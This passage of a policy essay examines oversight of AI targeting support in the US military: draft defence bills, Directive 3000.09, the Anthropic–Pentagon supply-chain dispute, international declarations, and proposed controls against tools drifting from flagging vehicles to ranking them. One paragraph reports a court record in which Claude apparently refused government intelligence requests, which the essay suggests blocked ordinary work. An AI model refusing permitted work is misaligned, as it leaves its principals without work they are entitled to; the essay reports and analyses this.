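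Congress did not define the terms for judging that risk. The team has until June 2027 to finish its framework and until January 2028 to assess major systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year. The Maven Smart System easily qualifies, but an assistant that one targeting cell has built inside it might not. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the team, would be assessing the Maven Smart System while also overseeing it.

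Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to send Congress an unclassified notice within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, giving the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. The directive doesn't apply to ranking targets with Maven, so a unit that starts doing this needs no waiver and triggers no notice. Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, which must report by 31 January 2027, partly on how to keep human decision-making appropriate. As of 30 June 2026, no public material showed that the Pentagon had set it up.

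Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposed AI Guardrails Act would turn some limits into prohibitions. It covers autonomous weapons that kill without human authorisation, mass surveillance of Americans, and the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. It would therefore apply if the person who approves a strike were removed, but not if software took over the tasks that come before approval.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 authorisation act would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". The directive would cover the ranking of targets for the first time. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) finds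 the House text less specific than the Senate's and more deferential to the Pentagon, whose officials would write their own rule.

The Senate committee's text requires records of the data and logic behind target selection, ways for people to intervene, and a repository of failures and near misses. Such records could reveal new tasks and heavier reliance on AI, though only after the fact. The text assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

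None of this was law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, while the Senate failed to open debate on its own bill. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Unless enacted, both bills expire on 3 January 2027, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would start again. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate text is largely based, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee, so similar provisions may well return.

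### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also set limits, in the contract or in the model itself. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company would not allow its Claude models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy on the terms vendors must accept, and the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful use.

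PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a column sympathetic to the Pentagon, sets out both sides' reasons. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. The Pentagon argued that commanders couldn't be certain that a model with such restrictions would perform a lawful task when they needed it. It had some evidence for this, since the court record describes Claude refusing government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence.

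A commander shouldn't have to discover a supplier's rule in the middle of an operation. But a model can do a lawful task badly, and the supplier may know more about its model's failures than the customer does.

After talks broke down, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. He issued the formal determination on 3 March, four days after announcing the decision, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Pentagon based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

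In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic under the narrower of two supply-chain risk statutes, which defines such a risk as an adversary that may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other statute, which covers any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of a technology. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate".

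On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the petition and warned that no company could promise safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing because it saw no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, although three cases are weak evidence for a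 forecast.

Neither outcome would settle much about target recommendation, because the two restrictions allowed nearly all of it. An analyst could use Claude for every step of the warehouse example, up to the draft nomination. As long as a person then approved the strike, no fully autonomous weapon would be involved. The restrictions would prohibit removing that person, but they would still be met if she stayed and stopped checking. "Any lawful use" is looser still, since it permits in advance every new task that isn't illegal.

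Enforcement was also imprecise. On a classified network, a supplier has to rely on the contract or on training the model to refuse. The refusals in the court record seem to have blocked ordinary intelligence work that neither restriction covered, while a harmless-sounding request to put the warehouses in order might well succeed. The June memorandum limits suppliers further by directing agencies to write contracts that stop them from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. If a supplier learned that staff were using a summarising tool to choose targets, it could complain, but it couldn't switch the tool off without that approval.

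### International positions

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. It hasn't asked for a similar ban on decision-support tools. It says these tools should help people make the judgements that humanitarian law requires, not replace them. This principle is meant to guard against heavier reliance on the tools, but the committee has no power to inspect a targeting cell.

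The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The summits cover military AI in general, including decision support. About 60 states, not including China, endorsed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul, which calls for appropriate human involvement and states that responsibility can never pass to machines. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the outcome, and the United States and China did not. The documents are voluntary, so a government that breaks its commitments risks embarrassment but no legal penalty.

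In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/239 by 159 votes to 2. It asked states for their views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons. A resolution the following year called for informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The resolutions put decision support on the UN's agenda, but neither limits the tasks that militaries can delegate to AI.

The most useful wording for limiting scope creep is in a political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have since endorsed. It calls for military AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. A state that took this seriously would define and test each added task. But each state decides what counts as well defined, so a ministry could cover all eight tasks by writing "support to targeting".

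### From flagging vehicles to ranking them

An armed force can adopt stricter limits without waiting for a treaty or a new law. Five controls are practical with existing software.

| Control | What it would catch | Who enforces it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written task boundary | New tasks and new applications | The commander who signs it | Vague verbs such as "support" permit almost anything |
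| Fresh test for each added task | New tasks, and new applications if testers use local data | Testers from outside the unit | Nobody tests a change that nobody has noticed |
| Log of rejected recommendations | Heavier reliance | Auditors with access to secret files | It omits vehicles ranked too low for anyone to open |
| Minimum review time | Heavier reliance | The software, by locking the approval button | A reviewer can wait without looking |
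| Authority to withdraw a function | Any form, once somebody has noticed it | An officer whose career doesn't depend on the number of strikes | Staff may have forgotten how to work without it |

An armed force might use a vision model to flag vehicles in drone video so that analysts know which clips to watch. An officer might then want the software to rank those vehicles for attack.

The existing boundary might read: "The model may flag vehicles in video from the northern province for an analyst to review. It may not score, order or nominate them for attack." The officer's request breaks this boundary, so the commander has to refuse it or sign a new boundary. The new boundary must also define "rank", because ranking vehicles by how likely they are to be rocket launchers, how valuable they are to destroy or how easy they are to hit would produce three different lists.

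A test of how well the model detects launchers can't justify using it to rank vehicles for attack. Suppose the model finds nine of the ten launchers in some footage, which gives it a detection score of 90 per cent. If the ranking function places only four of those nine among the first ten vehicles, reviewers who have time for ten will see four launchers and six other vehicles, while the detection score is still 90 per cent. Testers also need to identify the other six, because empty army lorries would waste the reviewers' time, but farm trucks would mean that the software had put civilians at the top of a list for attack.

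Once the function is in use, reviewers should record each rejection with the vehicle's rank and the reason. If 15 of the first 20 rejections are water tankers, engineers know what to fix. The software could keep the approval button locked until the reviewer has opened the original video and a minimum time has passed. Together, these two conditions would make it harder to approve a label without seeing the vehicle, though they can't force the reviewer to think.

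Commanders must be able to withdraw the ranking without losing the flags, or they will hesitate to withdraw it. They should agree beforehand on what would trigger withdrawal, for example finding two civilian vehicles among the 50 ranked highest in a week. Staff could work one shift a month without the ranking, to stay practised in the older method and see how much they depend on the new one.

Drift would be harder to catch, because nobody may have asked for a ranking. If the screen lists flagged vehicles by confidence score, analysts under pressure may start at the top and pass the first few to the strike cell. The software hasn't changed, so no test takes place. A good boundary would prevent this by requiring the screen to list flags chronologically and forbidding analysts to pass them on as nominations. Without such a boundary, an auditor could compare the nominations with the flags. If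 45 of 50 nominations came from the top 50 of 300 flagged vehicles, staff might be treating the confidence score as a ranking. But the score might also be good at picking out real targets, so the auditor would have to check the evidence for each nomination too.

### The cost in speed

Commanders may object that fixed limits slow decisions in war, and that delays also kill people. If a launcher will fire in four minutes, an officer who must spend at least ten minutes on review will act too late, and the rocket may land on a town.

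Hegseth wrote in his January strategy memo that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". In April the Pentagon approved, without public disclosure, a revised targeting doctrine that envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's warning that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, but this describes present policy rather than the future use the doctrine discusses.

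Of the five controls, only the minimum review time necessarily delays an individual strike, and it can vary by target. A ten-minute wait matters little for a building that has stood for years, but a launcher preparing to fire needs a much shorter minimum, or none. An exception for urgent targets would give staff a reason to call more targets urgent, so the log should record who used it and how often.

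Testing is a bigger burden when software changes quickly. Maven's first field trial had six updates in about eight days, so a two-day test after each one would have taken twelve days in total. An armed force could instead run a short automatic test overnight when engineers improve how the software does its existing task, and save the full test for when it takes on a new task, such as ranking instead of flagging.

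Sometimes even two days will be too long because an enemy has changed its tactics and soldiers are dying. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 already lets the deputy secretary waive the usual review when there is an urgent military need. A commander could have a similar power to grant temporary waivers for decision support. For example, she might allow ranking for 14 days after a short test, and the software would then turn ranking off unless it had passed the full test.
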